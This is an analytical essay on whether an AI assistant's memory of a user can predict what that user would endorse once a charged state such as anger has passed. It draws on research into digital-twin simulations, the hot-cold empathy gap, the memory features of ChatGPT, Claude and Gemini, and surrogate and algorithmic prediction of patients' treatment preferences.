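# Using a user's memory and interaction history to predict calm-state preferences

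## Calm-state preferences, general priors and assistant memory

People who are angry, drunk or distressed sometimes ask an AI assistant to do things they would not ask for the next day. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now carry information about each user from one conversation to the next. In principle, an assistant could use this information to predict which of these requests the user will stand by. It is less clear whether such a prediction would be better than one based on general knowledge of how people behave.

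Suppose a user named Dana, furious late at night, asks her assistant to send a resignation email. Three months earlier, in a calm conversation, she said she wanted to stay in the job until spring. The assistant also knows the outcome of four earlier requests she made in anger. She later disowned one and stood by the other three, though two of those three are more than two years old. Her statement about this job is evidence against sending the email, while her history of standing by angry requests is weak evidence for sending it.

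### What a calm-state preference is

A charged state is a temporary state, such as anger, intoxication or acute distress, that changes what a person asks for. A user's calm-state preference is what the user would endorse about a request once that state has passed. For Dana, it is what she would think of sending this email, tonight, in these words, once she is no longer furious. Predicting only whether she would resign or stay would miss part of this preference, because she might still want to leave but regret the second paragraph, or stand by every word but wish she had waited for her bonus.

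The definition removes only the anger. If Dana learned this evening that her manager had given her promotion to a colleague, she will still know it tomorrow. What she said about spring when she was last calm is evidence of her calm-state preference, possibly very good evidence, but the two may differ because she said it before tonight's news.

Her instruction, which is clearly to send the email, is distinct from her calm-state preference. Her interests are distinct from both. If the job is ruining her health, leaving might be good for her even if a calm Dana would be appalled to find that she had resigned. An assistant that sent the email for that reason would be acting on its own view of her welfare, rather than on a prediction of her view when calm.

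Philosophers who write about a person's good often appeal to what the person would want if ideally informed. An ideally informed Dana would know, for example, that the company plans to close her office in January, which she would not learn just by calming down. Her calm-state preference is therefore a more modest target. Somebody can also check it, at least roughly, by asking her next week, which is not possible for her ideally informed preference.

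### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein coined the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for a systematic error people make when they predict, in one emotional state, what they will want in another. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, Kang and Camerer (2013) explain that people in a calm, or "cold", state misjudge how much thirst, fear or craving will change what they want and do. They cite smokers who, when they had no craving, underestimated how much they would value a cigarette once the craving came. Conversely, people in a "hot" state tend to treat the present feeling as lasting, and so misjudge what they will want when it has gone. Dana risks this second error tonight, but she may have made the first one three months ago, when she calmly pictured staying until spring and underestimated how bad the bad days would feel.

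Kang and Camerer's own experiment bears on that possibility. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 unpleasant foods, such as pigs' feet and canned oysters, while scanning their brains. For each food, participants bid between $0 and $4 to avoid eating it. In the first block of trials, they only imagined that their bids would count. In the second block, the bids did count. A computer would pick one trial and draw a random price between $0 and $4, and anyone who had bid less than that price had to eat two or three spoonfuls of the food.

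People bid more when the choice was real. The opposite result was possible, because people choosing hypothetically may also underrate the pain of parting with money, which would have inflated their hypothetical bids. The result suggests that they underrated the disgust more than the pain of paying. Everyone made the hypothetical choices first, so the order may explain some of the difference, and disgust at an oyster is quite different from anger at a manager. Still, the detached valuation was arguably the mistaken one here.

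A similar gap appears when one person predicts another's choices, which is closer to the assistant's position. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, analysed responses from 133 students. Some chose for themselves, and the rest predicted those choices. Each student saw 90 problems, each offering a choice between a gamble and a sure amount with the same expected value. The table shows the average share of problems in which the choosers took the gamble and the share the predictors expected. A "small" probability is one below 50%.

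| Type of gamble | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Small chance of a gain | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Small chance of a loss | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Large chance of a gain | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Large chance of a loss | 0.66 | 0.58 |

In every row, the prediction is closer to an even split than the real choices are. The predictors knew which emotion was involved but underestimated its strength. For small chances of a gain, the choosers rated their elation at winning 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predictors guessed 0.45. Sun and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to this underestimate, rather than to a misjudgement of how much an emotion of a given strength would affect the choice. The study covered mild, anticipated feelings about gambles, not fury. Its predictors were human, and a language model may well make different mistakes.

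Calm is still a sensible reference point, because anger usually passes within hours or days and Dana will live with the result of a resignation for much longer. But calm people also make mistakes, and anger can be justified. If Dana's manager has just withheld her pay for the third time, she has good reason to be furious and may see the matter the same way next week. An assistant that discounted every angry request would already have been wrong about Dana three times out of four.

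### The general prior

An assistant that knew nothing about Dana could still make a forecast from the hour, the fury in the message and the difficulty of taking back a resignation. It might conclude that most people in this position would be glad of a night's delay. This forecast is a general prior, meaning that it is based on what people in general want in such a situation and uses no information about this user. It can still take into account quite specific details of the situation. A language model could form a general prior from its training data, and a designer could supply one from survey data.

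A user's personal record is everything the assistant holds about them, including saved memories, summaries and past conversations. The record is useful for predicting calm-state preferences only if adding it makes the forecast more accurate than the general prior alone. If Dana wants what most people want, even a perfect record of her past will lead to the same forecast as the prior, and using it will reduce her privacy without improving the forecast. How much a record improves accuracy is a separate, empirical question.

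### How an assistant remembers

A language model does not ordinarily learn from a conversation in the way that a person does. Its parameters stay as they were when Dana closes the window. What the companies call memory is mostly text that a separate system stores and later puts back in front of the model. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark of the ways in which stored memories distort answers, write the simplest version like this:

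$$\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}, \qquad p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_u$ is the set of stored statements about user $u$, and $q$ is the user's new message. The system joins the two into a prompt $p$, from which the model $f_\theta$ generates the reply $y$. In this version the model receives every stored statement with every message, relevant or not. An entry about Dana's plans for spring would be in the prompt even when she asked for a soup recipe.

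Some of the stored text consists of saved facts, which are short statements the system records because the user asked it to or because they seemed useful. Some systems also keep a running summary, which a background process rewrites as new conversations come in. A system may also use retrieval, searching old conversations for passages relevant to the current one and copying them into the prompt.

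Commercial products mix these methods, and outsiders know only some of the details. Pulipaka and colleagues infer from system prompts (the background text a model receives before the user's first message) extracted by users that assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a more selective method, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response and does not search the user's history every time.

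These differences matter for Dana. "Wants to stay in her job until spring" is just the sort of line that a list of saved facts would catch. Her four angry requests are harder to hold, because each is an event with a sequel. The outburst may be in one conversation and her later verdict on it in another. A summary could flatten all four into "has had conflicts at work", and a search could bring back an outburst without the conversation in which she stood by it. Nor do the help pages for ChatGPT and Claude describe any state label, meaning a note stored with a memory about whether the user seemed calm or charged at the time. (What a system ought to store from an angry conversation is a question of its own.)

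Stored text also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes the company's attempts to deal with this. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, was a list of saved facts, which OpenAI says tended to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on past chats to curate memories. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process. In OpenAI's example, an entry about a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes an entry about a past trip once July is over. This works when the passage of time alone makes an entry out of date. But if Dana gave up on the job six weeks ago and never mentioned it, the entry about spring is just as stale, and the system can't tell that from the date.

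### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

ChatGPT has the widest range of declared sources. OpenAI says ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Claude saves a set of separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, it can also search old conversations on request. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, including free ones. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalized insights" and keeps standing instructions until the user deletes them. Some users can also let it draw on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube.

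The products differ most on sensitive material, which would include much of what people say in distress. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of the current design, says that users can allow Claude to store these topics, and that a notice then appears each time it saves one. Claude does not store certain other topics, including criminal history and immigration status, whatever the setting. Gemini, with Memory on, may use sensitive information from the user's chats to personalise its answers. OpenAI warns only that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Dana's plan to stay until spring is ordinary work context, which any of the three could keep. If she had mentioned that the job was giving her panic attacks, Claude would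 probably not have stored that unless she had changed the setting.

All three companies let users see what the assistant remembers, though some show more than others. Claude's settings list every topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT shows a summary that the user can correct, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details. A "Sources" panel can appear under a reply to show which memories or chats contributed, but it may also be incomplete.

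Gemini gained a comparable page, called Memory summary, in November 2026. Users can rewrite or delete any line, and Gemini keeps a history of the changes, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Officially, the page is for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account outside the country. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that the reviewer's profile was remarkably accurate overall but confused some of his actual interests with experiments he had run using Gemini. A system that can make this mistake could presumably also mistake an angry remark for a lasting preference.

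Deleting remembered information can take more than one step. On ChatGPT, deleting a chat leaves any separate saved memory in place, and the "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references without erasing the source. On Claude, deleting a conversation also leaves the memory entries that came from it. On Gemini, removing a line from the summary does not delete the original chat, and Google tells users to delete the chat itself if they want to stop personalisation from it.

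Switching memory off also does not necessarily erase it. Anthropic offers one option that pauses memory and keeps what is stored, and another that permanently deletes everything. Turning off Gemini's memory stops it from saving new memories but, as Engadget notes, does not delete what it has already learned. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete past chats, and OpenAI may still make "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations.

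Each product also offers a temporary or incognito chat that adds nothing to memory. If someone used these chats whenever they were upset, what the assistant remembers would make them seem calmer than they are.

Retention periods can also change the evidence. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Two of the angry requests Dana stood by are more than two years old. The default setting would have deleted those chats, leaving at most two of the four requests, possibly including the one she disowned.

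## How much a personal record adds to knowledge of people in general

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from surveys. Researchers give a language model information about a real person, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. They often call the simulated person a digital twin. These studies do not involve angry late-night requests, but they test the assumption behind using Dana's record, that a model predicts a person better when it has more information about them.

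### Simulations built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported an early and hopeful result from a study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and did so again two weeks later. A language model read each transcript and answered the survey on that person's behalf. In the first version of the paper, the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

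That figure is less impressive than it sounds because many survey questions have one popular answer. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and their revised paper includes comparisons that show how much this matters.

| Basis of the forecast | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
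| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the participant, would score 59.3%, which is already 75% of the 79.5% people score when they repeat the survey themselves. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between these two scores the personal information closes. Demographic details close about a twentieth of it, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds. This is the best evidence that a personal record can add a good deal to knowledge of people in general.

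One worry is that the interviews already contain the survey answers. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. They estimate that the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Such inferences are a legitimate use of a record, but they work best for facts about a person's life. Dana's assistant could use them to work out that she has a manager, but they are less obviously suited to predicting whether she will regret an email.

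Park and colleagues also found that the model predicted almost as well without the whole transcript. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when a random 80% of the transcript was removed, and it was 68.7% when the model used bullet-point summaries of the interviews. This is encouraging for commercial assistants, which mostly keep summaries and fragments.

But the interview and survey answers did not help the model predict choices with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, in which they made decisions such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so there was something stable to predict. Park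 and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how their values affect their behaviour when they have something to gain or lose.

Dana's calm-state preference falls somewhere between the two. It resembles a survey answer because it is a judgement about a request, but the request affects her income and her relationships at work. What she has told the assistant about her values may be a poorer guide to this preference than to her opinions on public spending.

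### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a more discouraging result. The study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave the model each person's full answers, which ran to roughly 128,000 characters. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 did. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a particular job.

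Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. To calculate accuracy, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. To calculate correlation, they measured, for each question, how closely higher answers from people matched up with higher answers from their twins.

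| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Predictions from the full record were no more accurate than those from 14 demographic details. The difference of 0.002 could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The full record did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

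High accuracy doesn't guarantee high correlation, or the reverse, because the two measure different things. Suppose three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on the scale from 1 to 7. A forecaster who predicts 5 for all of them misses by two-thirds of a point on average and has an accuracy of 0.89, without telling them apart. Another forecaster, who predicts 1, 2 and 3, ranks them perfectly and has a correlation of 1, but she misses each answer by three points, so her accuracy is only 0.5.

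An assistant needs both correlation and accuracy. Correlation shows whether Dana's record helps distinguish her from other angry employees, and accuracy shows whether the record brings the forecast closer to what she will think. In the mega-study, the full record improved correlation slightly and barely changed accuracy. A model could correctly infer from the record that Dana is more impulsive than most people and still be as wrong about how she will feel tomorrow as it would be without the record.

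The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues think the underlying model's training data may represent such people better. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the version published in *Science Advances*, the twins also tended to stereotype, for example by answering as an average woman would instead of as the individual woman. It may be possible to reduce the differences in accuracy between groups. In Park and colleagues' newer simulations, using interview and survey answers together reduced the gap between education groups from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, which is no larger than the gap in people's own consistency.

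The twins' correlation with their human counterparts also varied by type of question. It was higher on questions about conflict, such as how confident people were in their ability to manage it, and lower where one answer was more socially acceptable, because the twins tended to choose that answer. Regretting an angry resignation is the socially acceptable response, so a model might predict that Dana would regret one whether or not anything in her record supports that prediction.

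### Average answers, stable differences and noise

A model with 500 of someone's answers might predict the next one badly because it is missing something real about the person. The person's answers could also be partly random, in which case no record would help. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated these two causes in *Item-Mean Surrogates*.

Their method starts from the item mean, the average answer people give to a question. Each person's answer is the item mean plus that person's deviation from it. Part of the deviation is stable, meaning that it recurs when researchers ask the same question again, and the rest is noise. The stable part consists of a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people on all questions, plus a part specific to this question.

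Suppose Dana rates the statement "I would rather quit than work for an unfair manager" on a scale from 0 to 100, once in March and once in April. Dana's numbers in the table are invented, but the last column shows how much of the variation in real people's deviations Ahn and colleagues attributed to each part.

| Part of the answer | March | April | Share of variation in deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
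| Item mean | 40 | 40 | – |
| Dana's general tendency | +4 | +4 | 6.4% |
| Dana's view on this question | +20 | +20 | 54.8% |
| Noise | +6 | −4 | 38.8% |
| Dana's answer | 70 | 60 | |

The percentages come from Twin-2K-500, in which people answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions and 2,057 participants. The stable signal made up 61.2% of the variation in deviations, so a good forecast could have predicted much of that variation. Most of the stable signal was specific to the question, so knowing that somebody generally gives high answers would reveal little about what they think of unfair managers.

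The language model had each person's survey record, without their earlier answers to these 49 questions, and recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific signal. It recovered about a third of the signal from general tendencies, but those account for much less of the variation.

Ahn and colleagues then tested whether the models could predict answers better than the item mean. For each question, they used the average of other participants' answers as the forecast for everyone. The item mean scored higher than the model in all four datasets they examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The datasets were the mega-study, Twin-2K-500, a survey from the 2016 American election, and a collection of 210 social science experiments. In the mega-study, the model scored 75.8 and the item mean 76.9.

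The personal information still made the predictions somewhat specific to each individual. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the mega-study predictions between participants, so that each person received somebody else's, the small association between predicted and actual deviations almost vanished. But the models also had to estimate the average answer, whereas the baseline used other people's real answers. In the mega-study, the models' estimates of the average were off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Part of their disadvantage therefore came from poor estimates of how people in general would answer, which a longer record of one user would not necessarily improve.

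### Is the information missing, or does the model fail to use it?

The personas may have lacked the information needed to predict many of the answers. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the question-specific signal that the model recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation in deviations. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it accounted for only 0.4 points, although people's answers to those questions had almost as much question-specific signal. A likely reason is that the personas included party and ideology, which predict someone's view of a government policy well but most other things poorly.

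There is also evidence that the language model failed to use some of the useful information in the personal records. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on other participants' answers to each question and then gave it the same records. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.4% of the variation in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The regression had the advantage of first learning how the records related to each question. Even so, 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable signal, so better use of the records may not close the whole gap.

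Studies of fine-tuning, or further training a model on examples of the task, support the same conclusion. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on survey answers, and both recovered less of the question-specific signal than before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by fine-tuning a smaller model on interviews and surveys, but this result is compatible with the first because they trained the model on other people's answers to the same questions they later tested. With that training but only demographic details about each person, the model reached 62.2%.

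A company might see a similar effect if it had many users' later verdicts on requests like Dana's. It could then learn which details in a record are associated with regret. Until then, an assistant, like the untrained models, has a record but has not been trained on what the record predicts.

### Direct precedents and rich profiles

The most useful comparison in Ahn and colleagues' analysis is between the model with a detailed persona, which recovered about 10% of the question-specific signal, and people's own earlier answers to the same questions, which recovered 58%. The earlier answers did not recover all of the signal because they contain noise too.

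The accuracy scores follow the same order. Across 17 tasks in Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers scored 81.6 out of 100 as forecasts of their later answers, the average of other people's answers scored 75.6, and the model with the rich profile, which held hundreds of facts about each person, scored 72.7.

A direct precedent, meaning an earlier statement or choice by the same user on the same question, is likely to be far more useful to an assistant than a detailed profile. If Dana once wrote an almost identical resignation email in anger, and said the next morning that she was glad the assistant had held it back, the assistant would learn more from that exchange than from years of notes about her personality.

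Her statement that she wanted to stay until spring is close to a direct precedent on whether to leave the job, but it doesn't cover the wording of tonight's email. The four earlier requests she made in anger show whether she tends to stand by such requests. That tendency is loosely comparable to the general tendency in Ahn and colleagues' analysis, which accounted for far less of the variation than people's views on particular questions. If the comparison holds, what she said about this job should count for more than her record of three requests out of four.

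People keep facing new questions, so direct precedents are often unavailable. The next best evidence may be what they said on related questions. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a long-running panel of Dutch households. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's later answers. Because the test predicts later answers from earlier ones, it is closer to an assistant's task than most survey studies are. Some personas also combined a written summary with a search for relevant earlier answers, which resembles the way assistants remember.

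In a test on 500 people's answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no personal information. Background details such as age and income raised this to 50.7%, a summary of earlier answers to 52.1%, and a search for related answers to 53.1%. Information from past answers therefore added at most 2.4 percentage points over background details alone. Those past answers came from separate one-off surveys, so the model did not see people's previous answers to the recurring questionnaires, which might have served as direct precedents.

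The personas were least accurate on questions where people's answers varied most. This is partly unavoidable, because such answers are harder to guess. But these are also the questions on which an assistant would most need the user's record, because knowledge of people in general helps least.

Relevance also appears to matter more than volume. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from different selections of their other answers. A small set of answers relevant to personality did nearly as well as the full record, and demographic details alone did worse. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared two kinds of interview for predicting consumers' responses to marketing. Both generally predicted responses better than demographic details did, but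 interviews in which an AI moderator drew out richer answers had no detectable advantage over those with a static set of questions. An assistant that remembers everything Dana says may be no better at this forecast than one that remembers only the few conversations about her job.

### Tests on real conversations

Survey answers are tidier than a chat history, where people mention things in passing, ask on behalf of others, and rarely state a preference on a numbered scale. A few recent studies have used real conversations, but none tested predictions of calm-state preferences.

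The closest study is *AI and My Values* (2026), which built personas from participants' casual conversations with a chatbot and asked the participants how well the personas represented them. On personal questions, the chat-based persona received an average rating of 4.83, compared with 2.27 for an "anti-user" persona. It also did better than a persona built from a survey of the participant's values. The personas included inferred, concrete details that participants had never stated, which suggests that ordinary chat contains usable information. But outperforming an anti-user persona is much easier than outperforming a good general prior. People may also recognise themselves in an answer they would not have given, so a favourable rating is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

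*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) set a harder test, which was to predict how much two people had reported liking each other after a call. It used 355 pairs whose calls had played no part in building the twins. Predictions from questionnaires had a correlation of 0.242 with actual liking. Letting the two people's AI twins rehearse the conversation gave 0.277. Adding the participants' past ratings to the questionnaires gave 0.330, slightly more than the 0.321 that a model achieved by reading the real call. This fits the finding about direct precedents, since past judgements of the same kind were at least as informative as an elaborate simulation of the person.

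Researchers have access to large collections of real chat histories. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated their ChatGPT histories, more than 200,000 conversations in all. The accompanying survey recorded only their age, gender and country, because the study was about privacy. Another 300 users donated theirs for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) and answered questions about how often and why they used chatbots. To test calm-state forecasts, researchers would also need to know what users later thought of requests they had made while angry or upset, which neither survey asked.

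### From survey answers to angry requests

The surveys do not cover the charged state. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, noise raises an answer on one occasion and lowers it on another, so it tends to cancel out over many answers, but anger may push answers in the same direction every time. If Dana threatens to resign whenever she is furious, her threats will look like a stable signal even though she disowns each one later. The 58% figure describes how well one survey answer predicted another a few weeks later, and an angry statement could be a much worse guide to a calm judgement.

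The surveys also cover short periods. The two rounds were two weeks apart in Park and colleagues' study and about four weeks apart in Twin-2K-500. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's panels, which re-interview people every two years. The two-week figure was higher for 108 of the 131 questions they could compare. Much of the evidence in Dana's record is older than a few weeks, so it may have lost some of its value.

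Many of the discouraging results come from older models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, and the most favourable one comes from Claude Opus 5.5, but better models may not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting individual deviations in the mega-study, and Jia and colleagues found only small differences between three more recent models. Park and colleagues used different questions as well as a newer model, so their result does not show how much of the improvement was due to the model.

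Finally, a survey researcher can calculate the average answer to a question, but an assistant has no such average for people who try to resign by email late at night. It has to estimate what most of them would want the next day, and that estimate may be poor. If so, Dana's record could add more than the survey results suggest, because the general estimate is weaker. But better data on what other people later regret could equally improve the forecast more than any further detail about Dana.

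## Evidence from predicting the choices of incapacitated patients

Doctors often need to know whether a patient who can't communicate, such as someone in a coma, would want a treatment like dialysis. Many people have never written an advance directive, a document that states which treatments they would want, so a relative usually decides. Relatives tend to know far more about a patient than an assistant knows about its user, so the accuracy of their predictions is a useful test of how much personal knowledge helps.

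### Substituted judgment

In most American states, the law directs doctors to a surrogate, who makes decisions for the incapacitated patient. If the patient did not choose a surrogate, the law ranks the patient's relatives. The surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. For example, a son who would want dialysis for himself should refuse it for his mother if she would have refused it.

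*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about extending this idea to children, points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances with a moral claim that this decision is the right one to make. People can agree on what the patient would have decided and still dispute the moral claim, as they do over the earlier wishes of patients with dementia. Similarly, a correct prediction that Dana will regret her email does not establish that her assistant may hold it back.

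### How well relatives predict

Comatose patients can't say whether a surrogate predicted their wishes correctly, so researchers use imaginary cases and people who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives an example in which patients imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months recovery looks unlikely. Each patient says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

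A systematic review pooled 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. More than nine in ten scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, so many of the errors were about whether the patient would want to be kept alive.

Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and discussing treatment preferences with the patient did not improve surrogates' accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a later study of older adults and their partners, describes similar findings. After such discussions, surrogates seem less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, but they may be no better at predicting it.

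This appears to conflict with the survey evidence that a person's earlier answer to a question predicts their next answer to it very well. Shalowitz and colleagues say that nobody knows why surrogates are so often wrong. Family conversations may rarely cover the situation that later arises, so surrogates usually have no earlier answer to the same question. Surrogates may also forget what the patient said, or substitute their own wishes. An assistant that stored Dana's exact words would avoid the forgetting, but it would still have to decide whether a remark about staying until spring applies to tonight. Some of the errors may also come from the patients, whose answers about comas may be no more consistent than people's answers to survey questions.

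### A forecast from other people's preferences

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the surrogates with a general prior, a single rule for all patients based on opinion polls and earlier research. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it if the chance is smaller. Many scenarios gave no percentages. For those, the rule predicts that the patient will accept treatment if the scenario describes their prospects positively and refuse it if the description is negative.

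The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios suitable for this comparison were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma. Still, people who knew the patient did no better than a rule based only on the patient's medical situation.

Relatives could have real insight into the patients and still get this result. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose the same is true of 75 out of 100 patients. The rule predicts that all 100 would refuse, so it is right about 75. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that relatives correctly identify 15 of the 25 patients who would want to be kept alive, but wrongly predict the same for 15 of the 75 who would not. They are right about 15 of the first group and 60 of the second,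 which is also 75 patients.

If all errors count equally, using personal knowledge to predict exceptions improves accuracy only when more than half of those predictions are right. This is hard to achieve when most people want the same thing. If nine in ten angry employees would be glad of a night's delay, the assistant would need strong evidence from Dana's record to predict that she wouldn't be.

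The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this approach into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and then use the answers of similar people to predict what a patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first working version, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The task was to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

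The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on data that medical records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. The best model's average accuracy was 70.6%. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, so demographic data alone were enough to outperform a partner, at least on this one question.

### The patient's own reasons

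Some critics would object to a predictor of this kind even if it were more accurate than relatives, because it relies on the wrong kind of evidence. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using one to criminal sentencing. A judge should consider what makes this offender likely to reoffend, not the rate of reoffending among people of the same race. Similarly, a decision about resuscitation should depend on what disposes this patient to want it.

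The philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues tried to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material specific to the patient, such as emails, blog posts and past treatment decisions. Relatives and doctors could ask it what the patient would want. Earp and colleagues argue that its answers would reflect the patient's own values and reasons more directly than a demographic forecast does, and might also be more accurate.

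The evidence for greater accuracy is mostly indirect. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They point to the 85% accuracy that Park and colleagues first reported for simulated people, and say that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is not directly comparable with the surrogates' 68%, because it is relative to people's own consistency, whereas the 68% is the share of predictions that were correct.

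*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reported a less encouraging result when it tested whether language models could predict individual people's decisions in dilemmas about allocating kidneys. Showing the models 20 examples of a person's decisions in similar dilemmas produced little or no systematic improvement. But a small neural network, fitted separately to each person using the same 20 examples, predicted 82% of decisions in one version of the task and 76% in another.

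The examples contained useful information, but the language models did not use it. Dana's assistant might also have the right precedents in its prompt and still forecast badly. The result is weaker evidence against the P4, which would be trained on the patient's material, not just given it in a prompt. The dilemmas also concerned other people's treatment, and those decisions may be easier or harder to predict than decisions about one's own.

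A team at the National University of Singapore is building a version of the P4 that presents a person with a series of scenarios, learns how they weigh priorities such as longevity, comfort and independence, and applies this to new cases. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives neither the number of participants nor a comparison with surrogates. "Agreement" could mean that people accepted the system's suggestion after seeing it, which is a weaker test than predicting a choice they had already made.

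Even if the figure is accurate, it would not show that a chat history contains enough information for a good forecast. The Singapore system asks questions designed to reveal how a person makes trade-offs, while Dana's record contains only what she happened to mention. Her assistant could similarly ask her, on a calm day, what it should do if she ever wanted to resign in anger, and her answer would be close to a direct precedent.

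### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

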